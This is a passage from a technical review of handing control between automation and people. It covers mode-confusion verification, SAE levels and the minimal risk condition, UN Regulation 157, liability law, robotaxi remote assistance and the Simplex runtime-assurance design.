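The clean result in the last row depends on the generous assumption that the pilot knows when pressing the button did nothing. In Rushby's program, a press that has no effect leaves both the autopilot's state and the pilot's belief unchanged. A pilot who thought the press had canceled the capture would still be surprised. Rushby called the best solution "not obvious" and chose this one for simplicity. He also did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so the analysis supports the method but not any particular change to the MD-88.

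He then tested a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random moments, which produced many errors. They disappeared from the pilot's actions when he added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. A checker can therefore compare displays as well as mode rules, though this pilot never forgets to look at the light.

### When a display shows enough

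Degani and Heymann worked on the reverse problem of finding the least that an operator has to know about a given machine. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe the procedure in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. An analyst sorts the machine's states into classes that the operator must be able to tell apart, then merges states within each class wherever this causes no inconsistency. The resulting smaller machine is both a mental model the operator can safely use and a specification for the display.

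The condition for showing two states $s$ and $t$ as one, written $s \sim t$, has two parts. They must belong to the same class $c$, and every event must lead from them to states that the display can also show as one:

$$s \sim t \;\Rightarrow\; c(s) = c(t) \;\text{ and }\; \delta(s,e) \sim \delta(t,e) \text{ for every event } e$$

In the autothrottle example, the two classes are modes that protect the speed and modes that do not. OFF and HOLD can share one indication, because neither protects the speed and every action affects protection the same way in both. SPEED and LEVEL CHANGE both protect the speed, but moving the levers ends the protection in only one of them, so the pilot needs three indications in total. A light that showed only whether the speed was protected would always be correct, but the pilot could not tell from it whether moving the levers would end the protection.

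Displays can also fail the simpler test of showing the current state correctly. Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison checked whether a medical infusion pump always showed one of three messages while delivering medicine, and found that pressing a function key could replace the message while delivery continued.

### Checking a written standard

The same tools can work from a document, before any manufacturer has designed a display. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, modeled the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance from the car ahead. They tested four properties that make mode changes easier to follow:

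- The mode changes only when the driver does something.
- The complete state of the system and its inputs determine the next mode.
- The current mode, the inputs and what the driver can see determine the next mode.
- The current mode and the driver's action alone determine the next mode.

Failing the second is the most serious, because even a driver who knew everything about the system could not predict it. The standard has such a gap. After the car has stopped behind another car, the system may start following again automatically, but the standard does not specify under what conditions or in which of two modes.

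Byrnes and Sturton found 116 violations. To see which ones mattered, they combined a model of the cars' motion with a table of what a driver would do in each mode. For example, a driver who thinks the system is following the car ahead does nothing when that car slows, whereas a driver who knows it is on standby will brake. They called a confusion dangerous if it left fewer starting positions and speeds from which the driver could avoid a crash, even after correcting the mistake. By this test, 62 of the 116 were potentially dangerous in at least one of eight traffic scenarios.

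These counts don't measure how often drivers get confused. They also depend on the assumption that a driver can see only the car's speed, so a good display might remove some of the problems. The ranking is more useful than the total because designers can use it to find the ambiguities that could cause a crash.

### What a passed check leaves open

A successful check is another conditional guarantee, which holds if the automation behaves as the engineers described it and the operator thinks as they assumed. The second condition is much harder to establish. Rushby took plausible beliefs from sources such as training materials and did not try to reproduce any real pilot's thinking. That is reasonable for finding faults, since a design that contradicts a natural belief deserves attention whoever holds it, but it is weaker support for a claim that a design is safe. If an engineer gives the imaginary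 pilot of the autothrottle the correct three-state model, the search finds nothing wrong, but a real pilot with the two-state model is still in danger.

Real mental models may not resemble state machines much either. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for people to run in their heads. One proposal is to build them from questionnaires, but the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes extracting an accurate mental model as a challenge.

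The number of states is a more technical limit. Each additional on/off setting doubles the number of combinations, so 20 settings give about a million. Recording altitude to the nearest foot up to 40,000 feet would raise this to about 42 billion. Rushby avoided the problem by recording only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude or had reached it. Such simplifications are often safe for questions about modes, but they can remove the fault from the model. In some cases the actual values of speed and altitude matter, and later tools can handle a few such quantities. Bolton and colleagues report that one of these tools detected a known problem in the speed protection of an older version of the Airbus A320.

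The method also leaves out much of what goes wrong under stress. Rushby says his approach does not address operators who fail to recall the right model or are too busy to look at the display. A search that treats operators' knowledge as always available will also miss lapses like those in Sarter and Woods's experiment, unless someone adds those lapses as events, as Rushby did for forgetting.

### Bringing in measured behavior

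Recent work tries to make the human side of the model more realistic. Cui (2024), in *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic*, examined a Fiat Chrysler gearshift that returned to its center position after every push, so its position did not show the gear. A driver in neutral who pushed it once, expecting park, could end up in reverse. The design led to many accidents and a recall of more than 1.1 million vehicles. Cui modeled the driver's belief as degrees of confidence in several gears at once and found the error with 1,000 random simulations. But random simulations can miss sequences that an exhaustive search would find. Cui also assumed the degrees of confidence and left deriving them from studies of people to future work.

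Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use software to learn a coarse state machine of human behavior. A second program then determines whether any controller could keep a simplified driving scenario safe with a person who behaves that way. The behavior comes from simulations, so the result is only as realistic as they are. Faghihi (2026), in a University of Ottawa thesis, also learns state machines from simulations, but they describe an aircraft autopilot, so they help with the machine's side of the comparison and not the pilot's.

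*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a 2025 review for the Dutch government by van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, describes three on-road studies of the Tesla Model S, all of which recorded mode confusion. In one, participants believed the car was steering itself when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. They often realized their mistake only because a researcher told them or the car did something unexpected. In another, the researcher sometimes sped up when she meant to change lanes, because the lever for the automation was directly below the turn signal. A model checker would find this second problem only if someone had included using the wrong lever as a possible action.

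Inferring a mental model from such observations is difficult because a slow response, for example, may come from mode confusion, fatigue or inattention. Van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single measure fully captures mode confusion. Plum and Shi (2025) similarly note in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that behavior suited to the current mode does not prove that the driver knew which mode it was.

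It may be easier to use the two methods in the opposite order. A model checker can produce a short list of sequences that might confuse someone, and researchers can then run those sequences in a simulator and ask people what they expect to happen next. This would show which predicted confusions occur, and researchers wouldn't first need a complete model of how an operator thinks.

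## Human fallback and the minimal risk condition in driving standards and law

If a driver does not respond to a takeover request, something else has to bring the car to a safe state, which driving standards call the minimal risk condition. This usually means stopping the car to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

### Who has to stop the car

The 2018 edition of J3016, the taxonomy from SAE International, divides the work as follows:

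| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The driver, while the feature handles steering and speed | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who performs the fallback | The driver | The fallback-ready user | The system |
| Who must reach a minimal risk condition | The driver | The user, if the user decides it is necessary | The system |

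A fallback does not always end in a minimal risk condition. In one example from J3016, a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams encounters a crash scene and issues a takeover request. The user steers around the scene and drives on, so the car does not need to stop.

A Level 3 user does not have to watch the road but does have to be receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The user should also notice obvious faults, even if the car issues no request to take over. Under J3016, the user should take over if part of the steering linkage breaks and the car pulls hard to one side, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. A Level 4 system has to monitor the vehicle's condition itself.

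Some Level 3 features can stop the car on their own. A feature might pull onto the shoulder if there is a clear one, but otherwise need the user to take over. It remains Level 3 because it cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition everywhere in its operational design domain (ODD).

### Whether any stop counts

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that J3016 does not separate Levels 3 and 4 as clearly as it seems to. Under the standard, the minimal risk condition can vary with the type of failure and the circumstances, including the limits of the driving system. If a system can only stop in its own lane, then stopping there counts as its minimal risk condition, even when the lane is busy. The system always achieves this condition, so it is Level 4 by definition. Yet a system that merely stops the car when the driver fails to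 respond has long been the usual example of Level 3.

Smith proposes replacing the term "minimal risk condition" with two terms. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of the driving system. The expected condition is the state a working driving system should reach in that vehicle and place, which means a stop outside the traffic lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

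If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may satisfy both definitions, as the best attainable outcome and the expected one, because no driving system could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors needed to find a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best attainable outcome, but the expected one is still the shoulder. The driving system has failed, even if it responded sensibly to the damage. A Level 4 developer would promise that the system reliably reaches the expected condition, while a Level 3 developer would leave that to the person.

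Smith's proposal requires someone to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, which he admits is difficult. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. But without a standard independent of the system's own abilities, a manufacturer could reclassify a feature up to Level 4 by expecting less of it.

### UN Regulation 157, step by step

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h. The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but only systems that can change lanes to reach a stopping place may exceed 60 km/h.

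The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. Its rules for the handover work much like an algorithm:

1. While active, the system checks the road, the weather, its own condition and the driver. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over.
2. If it knows of an event in advance, such as the end of the highway, it issues the request early enough that the car could still stop before that point without the driver.
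3. If it meets roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or another unplanned event, it issues the request on detection. It does the same for a fault that keeps it from meeting the regulation.
4. The request includes a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The car also shuts off any film or other entertainment on its built-in screens. It keeps driving, and may slow down.
5. Within 4 seconds, the request becomes more insistent and includes vibration, unless the car is stationary.
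6. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk maneuver, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure it may start at once.
7. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach under the circumstances, which may be its own lane.
8. The system switches off. The car then stays put until someone moves it manually, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

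Step 2 determines how far ahead the system has to plan. If the car holds a speed $v$ for 10 seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s², it covers

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

| Speed | Distance during the 10 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A map can show the end of a highway 524 meters ahead, but sensors may not detect a fallen load until much later. If a car traveling at 130 km/h detects one 300 meters ahead, it has to start braking at 4 m/s² within 3.8 seconds to stop in time, long before the driver's 10 seconds are up. The regulation allows the car to stop during the takeover request if an obstacle blocks its path. It also requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. If braking at less than 5 m/s²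 can't avoid a collision, the system has to perform an emergency maneuver, using the full braking force if necessary.

The driver's 10 seconds to take over are therefore not the only protection against a crash, unlike the driver's attention in the BlueCruise crashes. The regulation also forbids the system from switching itself off because a collision has become hard to avoid, which rules out the most dangerous kind of sudden handover.

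### How the car checks that someone can take over

Regulation 157 requires the system to monitor the driver even when it needs no help. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, it must give a warning immediately, then issue a takeover request if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds.

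A driver who fell asleep just after passing both checks could therefore sleep for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request and another 10 before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 kilometers in those 55 seconds. This is the slowest response the rules allow if the car begins its stop at the first permitted moment, though a system that detected closed eyes could act sooner. The delay is harmless while conditions stay inside the ODD, and if a takeover becomes necessary during it, the car can still stop automatically.

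Being available is a lower standard than being attentive. A driver reading a book counts as available under the regulation because they blink and move normally. During a takeover request, however, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because their gaze is mainly on the road. A driver can take over without this check by holding the wheel and pressing a pedal hard enough to override the system.

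The regulation also guards against mode confusion. The off switch must resist accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press, and the car must ensure the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off. The car can't switch automatically to another mode that keeps steering or controlling its speed. On the USS John S. McCain, by contrast, steering control moved to a console whose operator did not know he had it.

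Like Ford's camera system, none of these checks establishes that the driver understands the situation.

### The newer rules

Driver assistance falls under a separate UN rule, Regulation 171, which has been in force since September 2024. It covers "driver control assistance systems" and treats them as SAE Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout, so a carmaker cannot get approval under it for a feature that lets the driver stop supervising.

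The UN is extending its automated driving rules beyond lane keeping on highways. In June 2026, its vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations take two legal forms, and neither became binding everywhere at once.

One form is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. Canada, for example, would probably do so through new or amended safety standards (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US government's position.

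The other form is UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals. As of October 2026, it was still legally a draft. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, the participating countries have six months to object. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation takes effect on adoption.

*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes new UN rules that distinguish between features that need a fallback user and features that don't. A feature that needs one must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

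This goes further than J3016, which allows a Level 3 feature to have no automatic stop at all. Unlike "minimal," the new term "mitigated" does not imply that the remaining risk is the lowest possible, but it still leaves open what counts as good enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes what SAE proposed on this point in April 2026 for the UN's guidance document. The proposed wording would require both kinds of feature to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their ODD. This is close to what Smith calls the expected condition, although a duty to aim for a safe location is weaker than a promise to reach one.

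The new rules also rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests to demonstrate safety and more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring of cars in use, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits systems that drive in many different places, for which no fixed set of tests would be enough. But a safety case is harder for outsiders to check than a 10-second minimum, which they can time with a stopwatch, because they need access to the manufacturer's evidence and the expertise to assess it.

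China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Times later reported that China had released a mandatory national standard for the safety of automated driving systems.

### Who answers for a failed handover

Regulation 157 governs what the car does and leaves the driver's legal duties to other rules. Each country therefore has to decide whether a person who was allowed to stop watching the road can be guilty of a driving offense.

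Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of user-in-charge, a person who is in a position to control the vehicle while a suitable self-driving feature drives it. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offenses arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A company called the authorized self-driving entity is responsible for the driving, and regulators can penalize the company. The user-in-charge still has duties unrelated to how the vehicle drives, such as making sure it is insured.

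After a takeover request, the user has a set period in which to respond. A user who fails to take over in that time can lose the immunity and become liable as a driver again. That seems fair for someone who ignored a clear request, but it is harder to justify for someone who responded a few seconds too late, as some ordinary drivers will.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow drivers to turn their attention away from the road while an automated system drives. The person who activates the system is still legally the driver and must remain alert enough to take over. The driver must take over without delay on request, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The second duty resembles J3016's expectation that a Level 3 user will notice a broken steering part. However, a driver who is reading, as the law allows, may not notice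 that the weather has become too bad for the system, and a court may later find that this was obvious.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) why such duties can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The operator may have had little control over what happened, but is easier to identify than a series of design decisions. Air France 447 is one of her examples.

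The Uber crash in Tempe partly supports her argument. The NTSB found fault with both the test operator and the company, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. However, the operator had been looking at a phone, so she bore some of the blame. Her argument also does not fit every case, since courts held companies partly or wholly responsible in the Benavides and Air France 447 cases.

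During automated driving, immunity for the user-in-charge directly addresses Elish's concern. It helps less during the handover, when a person may become legally responsible again before they have real control. A rule that returned responsibility once the driver had stable control would fit the evidence better than one that returned it after a fixed number of seconds, but it would be hard to apply because investigators would have to determine when the driver had understood the situation.

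### Whether an automatic stop makes Level 3 safe

Critics of Level 3 say that no design can make it safe, because it allows a person to stop paying attention and then depends on that person. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to a car, and the experiments on attention and takeover time strongly support it. These critics think carmakers should either keep the driver involved or build a Level 4 system that needs no driver.

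Defenders reply that a Level 3 car built to Regulation 157 does not depend on the person in this way. It issues a timed request to take over, keeps driving in the meantime and stops if nobody responds. If the driver is asleep, the car stops on the highway, which is inconvenient and carries some risk but is usually much better than continuing outside the ODD. The critics' objection applies more to Level 2, which may not issue a request.

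The defenders have a good answer to the problem of drivers who do not respond. They have a weaker one to the problem of drivers who respond badly. Let $r$ be the chance that the driver takes over, $q$ the chance that such a takeover ends in harm, and $s$ the chance that an automatic stop does. After a request,

$$P(\text{harm}) = r\,q + (1-r)\,s$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of drivers take over when asked, and that harm follows 1 in 1,000 takeovers and 1 in 5,000 automatic stops. The overall chance of harm is then about 1 in 1,090, more than four times what it would be if every driver ignored the request. Under the formula, a more responsive driver improves safety only when a takeover is less likely to end in harm than an automatic stop ($q < s$). A driver who grabs the wheel and swerves, as some participants did in the BMW experiment, takes over from a machine that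 might have stopped safely.

J3016 addresses this risk at Level 4, where a designer may block the user from taking over in order to reduce the chance of a crash. Regulation 157 lets the driver override the system at any time, but the car may weaken or suppress an input that it detects would cause an imminent collision. That exception could prevent the worst swerves, but it would not help much when a takeover goes wrong more slowly, such as when the driver drifts out of the lane after the system has switched off.

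An automatic stop also does not help when the system fails to detect that it has left its operating envelope. Regulation 157 requires the system to recognize every situation in which it has to hand over control, but fog is still hard to measure. The stop is not guaranteed to work after every failure either. Under the regulation, a system that can no longer meet the requirements because of a severe fault has only to aim for a safe transition of control to the driver. In that case the car may again depend on the idle driver, as critics of Level 3 fear.

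Experience on the road has been too limited to settle the disagreement. Honda leased only 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 feature in Germany in 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h. Cars approved under Regulation 157 must carry a recorder that logs interactions between the system and the driver. Its data could be combined with crash reports to estimate $r$, $q$ and $s$, but measuring the rare harmful cases would take a great many handovers.

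## When the vehicle stops itself: stopping places and remote operators

An automatic stop can itself cause a crash. A truck may run into a car that stops in a fast lane, and a car that tries to reach the shoulder may hit something on the way. A driverless vehicle therefore has to choose where to stop, and it may then need a remote operator to get it moving again.

### Choosing where to stop

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry paper, sorts automatic stops into two kinds. In a "park vehicle" stop, the car leaves the driving lane first, so it must still be able to steer, brake, accelerate and detect what is around it. In a "stop-in-path" stop, it makes a controlled stop where it is. The consortium prefers parking but lists cases in which stopping in the path is better, or is all the car can do:

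| What has gone wrong | Why the car might stop in its path |
|---|---|
| The main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic | The backup power may run out before the car can get to the side |
| An axle breaks, or the steering stops obeying commands | The car can't control its path well enough to park |
| Several sensors contradict one another | The car can't tell which of them is right |
| A swarm of insects blinds several sensors at once | A stop is better than coasting into something |
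| Heavy snow suddenly hides the road, or the road floods | Driving even as far as the shoulder may be dangerous |

A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let $m$ be the chance of a crash on the way to a stopping place, $\lambda$ the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the car once it is there, and $T$ the number of minutes it stays. If all the risks are small, the total is about

$$R = m + \lambda T$$

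The next table gives invented crash rates per 100,000 stops for a car that waits 30 minutes on a freeway. In the "one side blind" columns, the car has lost the sensors that cover the lane beside it.

| Stopping place | Getting there, all sensors working | Getting there, one side blind | Each minute stopped | Total, all sensors working | Total, one side blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 1 | 1 | 10 | 301 | 301 |
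| On the shoulder | 10 | 500 | 1 | 40 | 530 |
| Off the road, past the next exit | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

If all its sensors work, the car should leave the freeway. If it cannot sense one side, it should stop where it is, unless help will take more than about 55 minutes, in which case the shoulder is safer. The best choice depends partly on how soon someone can move the car, information its software may not have. Stopping in the lane is also less dangerous in a traffic jam, because the vehicles behind are moving slowly. The consortium did not specify when a car should give up on parking and stop in its path, and asked standards bodies to develop criteria.

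Braking in a straight line is the easiest maneuver to build, but it can be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, in which a car on a city street lost its remote driver and braked with another vehicle behind it. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would.

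### Stops that made things worse

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. In a recall filing the next month, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

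Clearing the lane would have been sensible after a minor side impact. Here the car had already stopped and only needed to stay there, but its software did not recognize that moving was dangerous. A human driver could have gotten out to look. A driverless car that can't check underneath itself has good reason to stay where it is after hitting something it can't identify, even if it blocks the road.

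A car that has stopped safely can still hurt people by blocking the road, for example by delaying an ambulance. The formula leaves out this harm because it counts only crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA identified a "pattern of driverless AVs" interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis out of emergency crews' way.

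### Two Teslas that stood still in live lanes

In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped in freeway lanes. At about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, a Model 3 was stationary in the center eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, when a semitrailer truck tried to avoid it but clipped it and pushed it into a second truck. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. Just after 3 a.m. on October 31, a Ford pickup rear-ended another Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

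Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which requires a report whenever a Level 2 feature was on within 30 seconds of a crash. For the Florida crash, the city, model, month and time all matched. Popa (2026) notes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that both reports list the car as stopped, with driver assistance verified as engaged. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the feature's operating area, calling them confidential business information.

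The reasons for both stops therefore remain unknown, and nobody has established that either car was performing a minimal risk maneuver. Electrek suspects phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but accepts that a medical emergency would also fit the Florida crash. If it was phantom braking, the fault was stopping at all. If the driver was unconscious, stopping may have been right, and the question would be why the car stopped in a live lane.

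### Advising a vehicle and driving it

Robotaxi and driverless truck companies keep people on call to help when a vehicle cannot proceed or its software has low confidence in how to proceed. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarizes their answers. Nearly all of them said that their staff only advise. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave the example of an unusual road closure. A specialist can suggest what to do, but the truck acts on the suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).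 May Mobility said that its staff can approve a maneuver the vehicle proposes that goes beyond its pre-approved behavior.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also says that its staff do not drive. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, in which a US-based team can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 3 km/h. Waymo said it had used this only in training.

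Tesla allows remote driving after everything else has failed, and calls it "the final escalation maneuver," according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Independent en Español's *Tesla reconoció que, en “raras ocasiones”, sus robotaxis pueden ser manejados* reports that operators can take control only when the car is moving at 3 km/h or less, and can then drive it at up to 16 km/h (10 mph).

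Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote driving is more useful than remote assistance because the person can take over while the vehicle is moving, before it reaches the difficult stretch. A remote driver could take a truck through several miles without lane markings. A remote assistant, they say, can help only after the vehicle has stopped, and the stop may disrupt traffic. But remote driving needs a much better network connection, and gaps in coverage break up the area where it can work. Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving, and the paper compares the two methods by reasoning through use cases, without a road test. Waymo describes assistance as less disruptive, saying that its cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for advice and usually resolve the question themselves.

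### Delay and bad advice

The companies gave Markey these figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote operator:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms for staff in the US, 250 ms for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
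| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

A remote driver sees the road late, and the driver's commands reach the vehicle late. Motional's delays total 380 milliseconds, during which a car would travel 1.7 meters at Tesla's 10 mph limit and 10.6 meters at 100 km/h, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Tesla's low speed limit therefore removes much of the danger. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has identified a similar threshold for remote assistance.

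Waymo says its cars get advice from remote assistants within seconds on average, so the extra 100 milliseconds needed to reach its staff in the Philippines add little to the delay. The bigger problem is that traffic can change while the car waits. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous or outdated advice.

According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Markey's office raises the possibility that latency contributed, or that the assistant lacked a US driver's license, as Waymo's overseas staff may, but offers no evidence for either. A more basic weakness is that a car requests advice when its software cannot confidently interpret the scene or choose an action, so it may also fail to detect that the advice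 is wrong.

### What happens when the link fails

Several companies told Markey that a vehicle that can't reach its operator in time will typically pull off to the side of the road. Aurora says its trucks would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered a request. Brettin and colleagues identify a gap in this kind of plan, using the example of a construction site:

1. The automated vehicle reaches a construction site that lies outside its ODD and calls a remote operator.
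2. The operator guides or drives it into the site.
3. The connection fails halfway through.
4. The vehicle now has to stop safely by itself, in conditions for which nobody designed its automation.

The obvious backup is thus the system that needed help in the first place. The vehicle could hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that someone runs into it from behind. Better networks make this less likely but can't rule it out, because the manufacturer doesn't control the cell towers or how many people are using them.

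Brettin and colleagues propose that a vehicle should accept remote help only where it can still make an adequate minimal risk maneuver without the link. Suppose $A$ is the automation's own ODD, $R$ is the set of conditions a remote operator can handle while connected, and $M$ is the set in which the vehicle can stop safely by itself. A company that relies on the connection would operate throughout $A \cup R$. Under the proposal, the permitted domain is

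$$A \cup (R \cap M)$$

In the paper's example, the automation can drive on a dry highway at 80 km/h but not in rain. A remote operator may continue in rain if the vehicle has a separate system that can stop it safely in those conditions. Neither the automation nor the operator may continue in snow, even if the operator could see well enough to drive, because the vehicle has no safe way to stop if it loses the connection.

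Nobody can guarantee how the network will perform, so the rule instead sets a requirement for the vehicle, which engineers can test. It also makes remote operation much less appealing, because a company can no longer use it wherever the automation fails. The researchers acknowledge that a vehicle that met their requirement would be a Level 4 system. Their paper, which also has an author from Vay, sets out the rule but does not build or test the stopping system. That system may be hard to build, since it has to work in the conditions that were too difficult for the automation.

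### When many vehicles call at once

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help, and all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose this.

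If each car called once every two hours and each call took a minute, an average of 25 assistants would be busy, and 70 would be plenty. This assumes that the cars need help at different times. A power cut that turned off traffic lights across a city could make many of them call at once. If 1,000 cars called in the same minute, the last ones would wait about 14 minutes for one of the 70 assistants. Using the invented freeway numbers, 14 more minutes in a live lane would add 140 crashes per 100,000 stops. Traffic is slower on city streets, but cars stopped there can block junctions, which may strand other robotaxis that then call for help.

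A company could hire enough remote assistants for the worst hour, but most of them would have little to do the rest of the time. It could also design the cars to handle the most likely problems that affect many cars at once without remote help. A power cut may also take down the mobile network, in which case extra assistants wouldn't help.

### Whether remote operators remove the handover

When a vehicle stops somewhere safe before requesting advice from a remote assistant, nobody has to take the wheel within seconds. The assistant has as long to respond as the vehicle can safely wait, and needs no skill at the controls. This is better than asking a drowsy driver to steer, mostly because the vehicle can stop safely on its own. The remote assistant mainly helps it continue the trip.

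The assistant still has to understand an unfamiliar scene without having followed the trip. Bainbridge's operators could come in early to get a feel for the process, whereas a robotaxi assistant answers within seconds. Waymo says that its assistants do not passively monitor cars, so they avoid long periods of watching, which people do badly. But they also can't catch an exit from the operating envelope that the car fails to detect, because they see a problem only after the car requests help.

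A vehicle with a remote operator therefore still hands control to a person, and how much easier this handover is depends on whether the vehicle has stopped first. A remote operator who takes over a moving vehicle still needs driving skill and time to take control, and must also deal with a delayed view of the road and a connection that can fail.

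## Handing control to a simpler controller instead of a person

For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. One way to provide it is to put a second, simpler controller behind the main one. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes its aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. It has four parts:

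- The advanced controller does the job well but is too complex to verify. It can be a neural network or even a person.
- The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The monitor tracks the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
- The switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the machine.

Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, because the safety check happens while the system is running.

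*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can let the fast program rearrange the items and then check that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program instead, so the combined system always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

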